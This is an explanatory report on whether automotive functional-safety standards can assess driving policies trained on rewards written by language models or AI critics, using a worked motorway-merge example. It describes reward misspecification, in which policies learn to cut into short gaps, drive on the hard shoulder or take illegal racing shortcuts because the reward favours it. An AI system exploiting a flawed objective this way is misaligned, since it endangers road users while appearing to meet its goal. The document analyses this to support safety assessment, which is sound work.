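# Can functional safety standards certify systems whose objectives were machine generated?

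## Functional safety standards and machine-generated objectives

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Car makers have had a common standard for it, ISO 26262, since 2011, and standards bodies have since added companion documents for driving systems that can cause harm even when every part works. Engineers who follow these documents identify hazards, write requirements to control them, and link later design decisions and tests back to those hazards. *An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 2)* (Lindland, 2023) explains that each function inside a self-driving car's system must trace to a function of the whole vehicle, to a safety goal and to a specific hazard. This chain is useful to an assessor because people wrote its requirements and can explain them.

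An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a supervising driver. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train its policy, the part that chooses actions. The policy tries actions in simulation, a reward function (code or a formula) scores each outcome, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total score. Engineers used to write reward functions by hand, but some now have a language model write them, or train on the scores of a critic, a second model that judges behaviour. The result is a machine-generated objective, and the AI system that produced it is the generator. Few authors have asked whether the safety standards can handle such objectives, so much of the answer has to come from applying standards written for other cases.

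In a hypothetical case, a car maker is developing an ADS that joins a motorway from a slip road. Engineers described the task to a language model in a paragraph of English, and the model returned reward code. They read the code, thought it sensible and trained the system with it. The car now merges smoothly in most traffic. An assessor who asks why the merge is safe can trace the requirements back only as far as the reward code, which no engineer wrote.

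### The four frameworks

The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, which begins with ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018). Its twelve parts address hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The developer analyses these hazards, sets safety goals, and assigns each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how rigorous the later work must be. The developer then specifies requirements for the system, its hardware and its software, and verifies the work at each level. Many of the standard's requirements concern the development process more than the product.

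On 14 October 2026, ISO opened twelve-week ballots on drafts for the third edition of ISO 26262. The drafts include Part 5 (hardware), ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (supporting processes) and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (guidelines). *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the American safety organisation UL, lists artificial intelligence among the topics for the update and gives 2027 as the expected publication year. The Part 8 draft keeps two limits that matter for the merge function. It does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. It also exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, so the merge project could finish under the 2018 text.

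ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the risk that remains when nothing has broken. It attributes this risk to "functional insufficiencies", meaning inadequate specification or performance, and the absence of such risk is usually called SOTIF. Developers must specify the function, identify hazards and look for triggering conditions, which are the traffic circumstances that expose an insufficiency. They then improve the design or restrict the function, test it in known hazardous scenarios, and estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. The remaining risk must meet an acceptance criterion set beforehand, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, and monitoring continues after sale. The introduction to ISO (2022) lists unexpected behaviour of decision-making algorithms among the causes of such hazards and describes the listed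 causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. This first edition is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision, and the revision reached the working-draft study stage on 3 July 2026.

UL 4600 sets rules for the safety argument but leaves the vehicle's design to the developer. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision or any expectation that a person will step in. It asks the developer for a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. Each clause states a requirement and lists prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended, about things the developer may have forgotten. One prompt in the first edition was about lightning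 striking a moving vehicle. "We're standardizing the safety case," said Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Developers may use whatever sensors and logic seem appropriate. By inference, they may also use a machine-generated objective if they can justify it in the safety case. The third edition, published in March 2023, was still the latest in the American National Standards Institute's catalogue in June 2026.

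ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the only one of the four devoted to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue before it has agreed a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle, and leaves hazard analysis to those two standards. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. The document offers principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project.

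The limits of the document's scope are awkward for the merge function. ISO counts a trained model inside the vehicle as an AI element, so the policy is covered. But the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, such as a language model that writes reward code. It also excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle. That exclusion applies less clearly to the language model, since ISO's examples are things like external object detection, which affect a car while it drives. A later clause does cover confidence in AI development frameworks and tools in general. The contents list has a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but none for reinforcement learning. The heading closest to the present subject is "Alignment of intention", in an annex of the August 2024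 draft. The annex is informative, which means it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for two full International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is meant to be the foundation for later parts on particular methods, including machine learning, and those later parts would be a natural place for rules on training objectives. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a separate technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, begun in June 2026.

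### What "certify" can mean

These standards are voluntary, and meeting them does not amount to approval of a car. ISO does not issue certificates against its own standards. When people call a system "certified", they may mean different things. An independent body such as TÜV SÜD can certify that a company's development process meets ISO 26262. A public authority can examine a vehicle type and approve it for sale, which is called type approval; the European Union uses this system, partly under UN rules. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply with federal standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers always need evidence of compliance, but formal certification is compulsory only in some sectors and jurisdictions.

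A process certificate can show that a team followed its process without showing that the resulting system is safe. In ISO 26262, an audit examines a process against that process's objectives, while an assessment examines whether a characteristic of the system achieves the standard's objectives. An audit of the merge project could confirm that the team reviewed the reward code, stored it under version control and recorded a signature, even if the reward function teaches dangerous driving.

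Conformance to UL 4600 requires a self-audit and an independent assessment, but does not lead to a certificate. The assessor may work for the company, though Koopman encourages using an outside firm. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." For a machine-generated objective, whether a competent assessor has grounds to sign off therefore matters more than whether some body will issue a certificate.

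### Objective, safety goal and intended function

Three descriptions of the merge exist side by side in the project, and an assessor has to keep them apart.

The intended function is what the developer wants the car to do. ISO defines it as the "specified functionality" at the whole-vehicle level, and adds that the intended behaviour is whatever the developer considers nominal. For the merge, the intended function might be to join the nearest lane before the slip road ends, at the speed of traffic, without making other drivers brake hard.

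A safety goal is narrower. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's restatement of the standard's vocabulary, describes it as a top-level safety requirement resulting from the hazard analysis. One goal for the merge could be never to enter a gap so short that the vehicle behind has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.

The training objective is the reward code. It runs during development and never in the customer's car. Suppose the language model wrote the following formula:

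R = 10·M − 0.5·T − 100·C

Here M is 1 if the car reaches the motorway lane and 0 otherwise, T is the number of seconds the merge takes, and C is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. An engineer reading the formula would find terms for progress, efficiency and safety, with the largest weight on safety.

On a slip road in dense traffic, the car can take a short gap after 2 seconds or wait 8 seconds for a long one. If waiting carries no risk of collision, it scores 10 − 4 = 6. The short gap scores 10 − 1 = 9, less 100 times the probability p that the vehicle behind hits the car once it is in the lane. The short gap scores higher when 9 − 100p > 6, or when p is below 3%, so training would favour a manoeuvre that ends in a crash one time in forty. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.3%, which is still far too high for a manoeuvre that cars perform every day.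 If the driver behind brakes violently and just avoids the crash, no collision penalty applies. The formula has no term for that braking, so the policy can repeatedly break the safety goal without lowering its score.

A car that refuses every gap and stops at the end of the slip road satisfies this safety goal but fails at its intended function. It also creates a new hazard that needs its own safety goal. The written specification can be at fault too. If it requires only that the car merge before the slip road ends, a car that cuts in complies with it.

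The word "policy" adds to the confusion. In ISO 21448, a "driving policy" is the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions, whereas in machine learning the policy is the trained model itself. The standard does have a place for the trade-offs that a reward function puts into numbers, because it lets a scenario include "goals and values" as parameters of the intended functionality, such as putting the safety of pedestrians ahead of avoiding monetary damage. Under the definitions above, those priorities belong to the developer, so if a language model chose the weights 10, 0.5 and 100, the developer has to adopt them deliberately before they can count as intended.

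### Where a wrong objective belongs

The faulty merge reward fits most naturally under ISO 21448. ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. (The definition also covers a failure to prevent or detect certain kinds of foreseeable misuse.) ISO's first example, which is similar to the merge, is an adaptive cruise control system that fails to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front because its following distance was incompletely specified. In the merge, the missing term makes the specification incomplete, dense traffic is the triggering condition, and the cut-in is the hazardous behaviour. The definition does not refer to who or what wrote the specification, so it still applies when a machine wrote the reward.

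The definition does not mention reward functions, so treating one as a specification is an inference. A note to the definition supports this inference by extending the term to insufficiencies in derived requirements, even those that many organisations would not call "the specification". The National Academies make a similar point, writing that data specify the correct functioning of a machine-learned component and that this specification will always be incomplete. In reinforcement learning, much of that specification comes from the reward.

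The reward is not deployed with the system, so one could argue that the flaw relevant to the standard is in the trained policy. Even then, the flaw would hardly be a performance insufficiency, which ISO defines as a limitation of technical capability, such as limited computing power, sensor range or actuation. The policy is able to wait 8 seconds but has learned not to. The classification also matters less because ISO 21448 covers both insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies.

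The boundary with ISO 26262 is less clear. Ansys describes a systematic failure as one with a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, which fits a bad reward function well. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but points to the separate measures for them in ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and covers deviations from it. Which standard applies to the merge seems to depend on what the engineers had put in writing. Suppose they had required a penalty for making the vehicle behind brake, and the language model coded it with the wrong sign. The methods of ISO 26262 can find that error by comparing the code with the requirement. If nobody had asked for the penalty, there is no requirement to compare the code with, and only a SOTIF analysis of the merge itself is likely to expose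 the gap. When a team goes straight from a paragraph of English to generated code, most of its errors are of this second kind, which is harder to find.

On either reading, a wrong objective is not a random hardware failure, which occurs unpredictably during a component's life and follows a probability distribution. The hardware part of ISO 26262 requires developers to evaluate how such failures could violate a safety goal, and engineers commonly express the rates in failures per billion hours. Those rates contain no information about the reward. Every car with the merge policy has the same flaw from its first day, and how often the flaw causes danger depends on how often short gaps appear in traffic. Redundant hardware does not help. ISO describes a pair of processors whose outputs are compared every cycle, and notes that a failure escapes detection only if both processors fail exactly the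 same way. Two working processors running the merge policy would both choose the short gap, so the comparison would find no fault.

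## How AI systems write objectives for other AI systems

An assessor of the merge function has to find out early on how the objective was produced, because knowing only that it came from an AI system is not enough. A language model may have written the reward code once, before training, or a critic may have scored millions of simulated drives during training. In other projects, an engineer writes most of the reward by hand and a model supplies one term.

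These cases differ in what the assessor can inspect. Reward code is short, and an engineer can read each term and ask why a weight is 100 and not 1,000. A critic is usually a large neural network, so in practice the assessor learns what it rewards by running many driving examples through it and looking at the scores. A mixed objective has readable parts, but the assessor cannot tell from them how much the rest changes the result.

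### The reward-code loop

The best-known method for generating reward code is Eureka, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe how it works and compare it with a system of their own. Eureka runs in a loop:

1. An engineer gives a language model the simulator's source code and a short task description, such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" for a four-legged robot.
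2. The language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions in Python (eight per batch in the comparison by Cardenoso and Caarls).
3. A training program trains a separate policy on each candidate.
4. A fitness function, which a person has written in advance, measures how well each policy does the task.
5. The program reports the results to the language model, including how each term of the reward changed during training.
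6. The language model rewrites the most promising candidate into a new batch, and the loop returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds, the candidate with the best fitness wins.

A fitness function only has to score finished attempts, but a reward has to guide a policy that cannot yet do the task. In the merge, it is easy to count afterwards how often the car joined the motorway without a collision. If that were the reward, a beginner policy that failed every attempt would score zero every time and learn nothing about which failures came close. Generated rewards provide that information by adding intermediate terms for things like speed or position in the lane.

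Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of the tasks its developers tried. Cardenoso and Caarls nevertheless treat the fitness function as Eureka's main limitation, because Eureka automates the search for a reward but not the definition of good performance. A safety assessor would probably see this as an advantage. The fitness function is a human-written measure of success, and the assessor can compare it with the safety goals even if nobody can explain why the generated code looks as it does.

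Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of loop to a task close to the merge. They gave the language model the source code of Highway-env, a simulator of multi-lane traffic, with the reward function removed. Their prompt asked for a reward that would make the car drive fast, avoid hitting other vehicles and preferably keep to the right. They began with GPT-4 and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was cheaper and worked better in their tests. After each round they described the results to the model in plain language, including figures such as the collision rate, and the model proposed changes ranging from a small adjustment to a complete redesign.

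The first candidate rewards did worse than the one reinforcement-learning experts had written for the simulator, but after five rounds the candidates did better. Across three traffic settings, with 100 test scenarios in each, their average success rate was 22% higher than the expert reward's. The simulator's developers had tuned the training settings for the expert reward, so the settings did not unfairly favor the generated ones.

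However, Han and colleagues used a narrow measure of success, counting a scenario as successful if the car had no collision within 40 decision steps. A car that crept along or made everyone behind it brake could still have passed. The generated rewards had also gone through five rounds of revision with collision figures as feedback, while the expert reward stayed unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can write a working highway reward, but much weaker evidence that the reward captures good driving.

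### When a model also judges success

Some goals are hard to turn into a fitness function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted AI drivers for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They gave the language model that description and a list of the game's variables, but no formula for sportsmanship.

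In each of four rounds, the language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained drivers on five of them. A second model, which could process video, compared the five drivers in pairs and chose the better driver in each pair. A statistical ranking turned these choices into a single winner. A researcher then watched the winner drive and wrote comments, which went into the prompt for the next round.

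Ma and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times. When a person wrote the comments, all ten final drivers stayed within limits on time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track. Only three of ten did when a language model wrote them. The person had helped design the experiment, so a less expert reviewer might have helped less. The video model's choices between two drivers matched those of human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%), so poor choices do not explain the gap. The automated version lacked a person to tell the generator what was still wrong with the winning driver.

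The filter that chose which five of the ten rewards to train on may have contributed almost nothing. It checked each reward against the video model's earlier choices. In a later test, Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 such choices to do comfortably better than chance, and each run had collected at most 40. The researchers also set the limits on contact and off-track time themselves, taking them from the worst of five training runs of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level driver. They added the off-track limit because some drivers had been taking illegal shortcuts.

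Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, also has the language model define the measure of success. From a written description of the system and the task, the model proposes a metric and writes code to calculate it and to rank the candidate rewards. It does this three times, and the three "analysers" vote on the best reward in each round. Automatic checks confirm that the generated code runs, but they cannot confirm that the metric is sensible.

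Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt and Eureka on five simulated control tasks, including hovering a quadcopter and opening a cabinet with a robot arm. They ran each system ten times per task, then retrained policies on the ten final rewards with new random seeds (numbers that determine the random parts of training). The best LEARN-Opt reward matched or beat the best Eureka reward on most tasks. However, on all five tasks, the average reward from each system did worse than the hand-written reward supplied with the simulator.

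Results varied widely for the ant, the four-legged robot from the earlier example. With the hand-written reward, it ran at an average speed of 7.04 in the simulator's units. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards gave 8.07, but the average was 5.30. Eureka's best reward gave 7.82, and its average was 5.55. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that "the average-case candidate fails" and that developers need several runs to find a good one. They count a candidate as failing if it does worse than the hand-written reward, so a failed candidate can still produce an ant that runs.

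Cardenoso and Caarls used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, and saw much the same pattern with other small and mid-sized models of 2025. The models of late 2026 are far stronger and may well do better on average, but the variation between runs may persist, because a language model can return different code from the same prompt. Human judgement reduced that variation. When Cardenoso and Caarls replaced LEARN-Opt's metrics with their own, the ant's average rose to 7.01 and the standard deviation fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The best result dropped slightly, to 7.49, which would be worth accepting for the added consistency in a safety-related function.

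The final reward also has to be selected from many candidates. LEARN-Opt's analysers chose the best candidate within each run, but Cardenoso and Caarls used their own hand-written metrics to identify the best of the ten runs. Each run had five rounds of eight candidates, so each "best" reward was selected from about 400. An assessor who receives only the final file cannot see the rejected candidates or the criterion used to reject them.

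People and models divide the decisions differently in each system:

| System | Task description | Measure of success | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | People | Fitness function written by people | Highest fitness score |
| Highway driving (Han and colleagues) | Taken from the simulator's official documentation | Evaluation function chosen by the researchers | Highest evaluation score |
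| Gran Turismo (Ma and colleagues) | One sentence from the researchers | Video model's comparisons, plus a person's comments | Video model's ranking |
| LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso and Caarls) | People | Metrics written by a language model | Analysers' vote within a run; researchers' metrics across runs |

### The reward in the merge example

The motorway merge is a constructed example and its numbers are invented, but its loop follows the published ones. The formula with weights of 10, 0.5 and 100 was the language model's first candidate. Policies trained on it learned slowly, because most of the score arrived only at the end of a merge. The engineers reported this to the language model, which replaced the formula with a simpler one:

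R = S − 50·C

Here S is the number of seconds the car spends at its target speed, and C marks a collision as before. The car therefore earns +1 for each second at target speed and −50 for a collision. Suppose a simulated drive lasts 60 seconds or until the car hits something. A car that reaches the target speed after 15 seconds and holds it to the end scores 45. A car that reaches it after 10 seconds and collides 5 seconds later scores 5 − 50 = −45.

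The engineers wrote the task description. They also chose the measure of success, which was the share of simulated merges without a collision, and on that basis they selected this reward and trained the final policy on it. The language model chose the terms and the weights. In doing so it fixed an exchange rate between speed and safety, with one collision costing as much as 50 seconds at target speed, and no engineer had put that rate in a requirement. (Like the first candidate, the new formula has no term for the vehicle behind.)

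### Scores from a critic

A developer can also skip the code and have a model score the behaviour directly. Cardenoso and Caarls describe several ways to do this. A language model can rate a situation against a description of the desired behaviour. An image model can measure how closely the current camera view matches a sentence describing the goal, and use that similarity as the reward. A vision model can also choose between pairs of images, and the developer can train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Ma and colleagues object that none of these methods yields an interpretable reward function. If a model gave a patient merge 0.8 and a cut-in 0.6, an assessor would have no explicit weights to question behind those scores.

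Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses a critic in a commercial service. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator, and a Critic that evaluates the driving, all built on one foundation model. Waymo first trains large "teacher" versions of each, then distils them into smaller "student" models trained to reproduce what the teachers do. The Critic's teacher models produce signals for training student models and for building evaluation datasets. Its student models search driving logs for problems and give feedback on driving quality.

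The Critic influences the Driver's training in two ways. In simulation, the Driver learns from rewards and penalties through reinforcement learning, in a loop that Waymo describes as powered by the Simulator and the Critic. The Critic also flags poor driving in the fleet's records from real roads. Waymo then generates better alternatives to those events, trains the Driver on them, and tests the changes in simulation, where the Critic verifies the fixes. Waymo puts the new Driver into service only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase also at the core of ISO's definitions.

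The post does not give the reward's terms or weights, or how much of the reward comes from the Critic's judgement and how much from fixed rules, such as a penalty for contact. Waymo does mention that structured data about objects and roads supplies "strong verifiable feedback signals" for evaluation and reinforcement learning, which suggests that part of the reward rests on facts that software can check. The Critic's training signals count as a machine-generated objective whatever their share of the reward, but an outside assessor would still need to know that share. The assessor would also need to know who decided what the Critic should rate as good driving, which the post does not state either.

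### A mixed reward: Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA has published much more detail about a reward that combines hand-written terms with an AI model's grades. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a driving model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving and written explanations, then used reinforcement learning with a reward made up of a reasoning grade, a consistency check and a score for the path. The original October 2025 text defines all three.

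The reasoning grade comes from a large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason. This critic receives a camera view of the scene, a reference explanation from the training data and the explanation the policy has just written. It grades the policy's explanation from 0 to 5 on how well the driving decision and its causes match the reference. Full agreement scores 5, and an explanation with the wrong behaviour scores 1.

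The consistency check uses hand-written rules to translate the predicted path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compare these with the behaviour in the explanation. The policy gets 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the rules cannot extract a driving decision from the explanation.

The score for the path is also hand-written:

r_traj = λ_L2·‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ_coll·I[collision] + λ_jerk·J

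The first term measures how far the predicted path lies from the recorded expert's path. The second equals 1 if the predicted path leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, and J measures jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. The three λ symbols are weights. The definition does not give their values, but they must be negative for the terms to work as penalties.

People therefore wrote the grading instructions, the matching rules and the formula for the path, while the critic supplies one number. That number grades the explanation, not the driving, but it can still affect the driving through the consistency check. If the critic's grades teach a merging policy to write that it will slow down for a vehicle on the motorway, the policy earns the consistency point only when its path also slows down. An assessor who treats the number as only a measure of text quality could miss this effect.

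Vision-language models such as GPT-5 also wrote most of the reference explanations, using video and vehicle data, and people verified only about 10% of the total. *Alpamayo-R1* used GPT-5 again to evaluate the machine-written labels, and GPT-5's verdicts agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time. Because one model often grades the policy's text against text that another model wrote during reinforcement learning, a record that names only the reasoning model as the generator would be incomplete.

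Wang and colleagues chose a reasoning model as critic because, they argue, models are often better at judging answers than producing them. They report that reinforcement learning raised reasoning quality by 45% and consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. According to the October abstract, a large reasoning model measured the gain in reasoning quality. Training had rewarded the policy for explanations that the same kind of model scored highly, so the 45% is weak evidence that a human expert would find the explanations better.

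### Whether later versions changed the reward

Wang and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026. The new abstract still reports the 45% gain but no longer mentions feedback from a reasoning model. The simulation results also differ. The October abstract reported a 35% reduction in driving off the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters, compared with a model that predicts only paths. The January abstract reports a 35% reduction in close encounters and gives no off-road figure. These edits are only weak evidence that the reward itself changed.

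The first Alpamayo model that NVIDIA released, with 10 billion parameters, was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the reward in the paper did not shape it. Alpamayo 1.5, from March 2026, was trained with it. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with particular improvements in that model and offers scripts that let developers train on their own rewards. *VLADriveBench* (2026), an evaluation of how well such models' explanations match their actions, describes the purpose of that training as aligning the two. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, which came later in 2026, as also trained with reinforcement learning. Neither NVIDIA announcement lists the reward terms, so it is unclear whether these models learned from an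 AI critic's grades.

NVIDIA's newer training software, *AlpaGym*, does not require a critic. It runs a policy in a simulator, scores each completed drive and trains the policy on the scores. In its tutorial, NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward that has weights of +1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road and −0.01 for distance from a reference path. It advises developers to then add terms for the failures they see in the simulated drives. Every term in the example is readable, and a person could have written all of them. The tutorial does not present this as the reward behind NVIDIA's own releases. If a car maker builds on Alpamayo, an assessor therefore cannot tell from the product name what kind of objective was used, and would need the reward configuration for the exact version in use.

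NVIDIA proposes using Alpamayo 2 Super itself as an "evaluation critic" and as a teacher for smaller models that run inside the car. A car maker could train its merge policy to imitate this teacher without writing a reward. The merge policy would then learn the priorities in NVIDIA's undisclosed reward from the teacher's example, and the car maker's own files would contain no reward function for an assessor to read.

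## Setting safety goals and deciding how much depends on the objective

An assessor can work out what a safe merge is without reading the reward. Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 starts from an item definition, which briefly describes what the function does and how it interacts with its surroundings. Engineers derive the safety goals from that description, and the goals must not contain technical solutions, as Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*. Analysts also consider the item without its internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), so nobody can lower a rating by promising that a monitor will catch the problem. The merge function therefore gets the same safety goals whether a person or a language model wrote its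 reward, and keeps them if the developer later replaces the reward.

### Rating the merge hazard

Analysts often look for hazards with guide words such as "commission", where a function acts when it should not, and "omission", where it fails to act when it should. For the merge, commission means the car enters the motorway lane without enough room, and omission means it never enters.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analyzed a similar case for the American road safety regulator in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. Their system drives the car on divided highways and can prompt the driver to take over. One of its four hazards is a lane change into an obstructed or occupied space, which on a multi-lane road could cause a rear-end crash. But they excluded slip roads and assumed that the car changes lanes at constant speed. A merging car has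 to accelerate before its lane ends, so the merge needs a separate analysis.

Analysts combine a hazard with a driving situation to get a hazardous event, which they rate on three scales. For the merge, the event is the car entering the lane just ahead of a faster vehicle in dense traffic.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). If a vehicle travelling at 108 km/h hits a car that has merged at 72 km/h, people could die, so the severity is S3.

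Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in the situation, regardless of what the car does there. Joining traffic is rated E4 because a car does it on almost every motorway journey. One of the safety experts who reviewed an analysis for Nouri and colleagues warned that very detailed scenarios could artificially lower the exposure rating. "Merging at dusk, in rain, ahead of a motorcycle" would get a lower rating than "merging", although the same flaw in the policy could cause a crash in either case.

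Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that people would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm. The merge gets C3. The three ratings determine the ASIL, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a simple rule based on the sum of their numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The merge scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it is ASIL D.

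The C3 rating is the most open to argument. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver, which an ADS does not have. A developer could argue for C2, which would lower the result to ASIL C, because the driver behind can brake. But forcing that driver to brake is the hazard, so it would be odd to count the braking as a protection. Becker and colleagues also took the cautious view, assuming that their system's own driver could not step in quickly enough.

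Shinde and colleagues propose splitting controllability into two measurable properties. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate the car. "Transferability" is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time, on a scale from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no usable fallback). They compare the class claimed in the design with the class that tests support in a given place. A merge fallback might be rated T1 in the design but only T2 in tests on slip roads where parked vehicles block the hard shoulder. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or exclude those slip roads from the operational design domain. The proposal is not part of ISO 26262, but it would give an assessor a better basis for rating controllability than imagining a driver.

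### The safety goal and two requirements

The safety goal for the merge, never to make the vehicle behind brake harder than 3 m/s², is now rated ASIL D. Becker and colleagues wrote a comparable goal but left the clear distances ahead and behind as "TBD". A team has to fill in such numbers before it can test its goal.

Suppose the vehicle behind is faster than the merging car by Δv and its driver takes one second to react. In that second the gap shrinks by Δv × 1 s. Braking at 3 m/s² until the speeds match uses up another Δv²/(2 × 3). With 5 metres to spare, the smallest acceptable gap in metres is:

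g = Δv + Δv²/6 + 5

If traffic moves at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car joins at 25 m/s, it needs 14 metres behind it. If it joins at 20 m/s, it needs 32 metres. (The formula assumes that the car does not slow down after joining.) Two requirements follow:

- **R1.** When the car starts to cross the lane line, the gap to the vehicle behind shall be at least g.
- **R2.** If no such gap is available when the remaining slip road equals the car's stopping distance at 3 m/s², the car shall brake and stop before the end. From 20 m/s, that distance is 67 metres.

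A tester can check both requirements in simulation or on a track without knowing how the developer trained the policy. Neither requirement has a counterpart in the reward R = S − 50·C, and tracing the objective to the requirements should expose this mismatch. R2 also has a drawback, because if the stopped car restarts and crosses the line at only 10 m/s, it needs a gap of 92 metres.

Vehicle-level numbers like these must also be translated into requirements for the learned components. Hawkins (2025) does this for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The vehicle analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use that figure, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. R1 needs a similar limit on errors in measuring the vehicle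 behind. If the true speed difference is 12 m/s and the car measures 10 m/s, it calculates a required gap that is 9 metres too short.

### The same function under SOTIF

A wrong reward falls mainly under SOTIF, which assigns no ASIL. Becker and colleagues applied the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, under which a hazardous event needs analysis if it could cause harm and people could not easily control it. They used one set of safety goals for SOTIF and functional safety, although the safety experts they interviewed disagreed on whether SOTIF should have safety goals. The merge can likewise have one safety goal for both. But the developer can't use an ASIL D rating to decide how much work a reward function needs. The developer needs an acceptance criterion for that, such as a maximum number of R1 violations per million merges.

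Becker and colleagues identified 59 possible triggering conditions in sensors, algorithms and other parts of their system, and another 22 in foreseeable misuse. Several carry over to the merge: radar may miss a motorcycle, a vehicle in the next lane may be outside the camera's view, and object-tracking software may update too slowly for a fast-approaching car. These are failures to perceive the traffic correctly. They also mention that path planners commonly minimise a cost function that combines obstacle avoidance, smoothness and speed. Such a function works much like a reward, but Becker and colleagues had no actual cost function to analyse.

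The reward for the merge is available, and the search for further triggering conditions should start with it, although the safety goal should not depend on it. Suppose a car that uses a short gap reaches its target speed after 15 seconds and scores 45 if nothing goes wrong. Waiting for a longer gap takes 6 seconds longer and lowers the score to 39. If using the short gap leads to a crash with probability p before the car reaches target speed, and a crash scores −50, the expected score is 45(1 − p) − 50p, or 45 − 95p. That is higher than 39 whenever p is below 6.3%. Any condition that lowers the score for waiting, such as a long queue of lorries or a late view of the motorway, can therefore trigger the cut-in.

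ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The lorry queue is now a known hazardous scenario, and the developer can change the design, keep the function off such roads, or both. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with. The reward counts seconds at target speed in any lane, so a policy might learn to drive along the hard shoulder at 108 km/h. An engineer who measured only collisions in simulation would not notice this. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed find such cases through structured analysis, simulation and driving on roads and test tracks. When a road test turns up a new kind of scenario, they run variations of it in simulation. They thought it unlikely that anyone could find every unknown hazardous scenario.

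### Who carries the D

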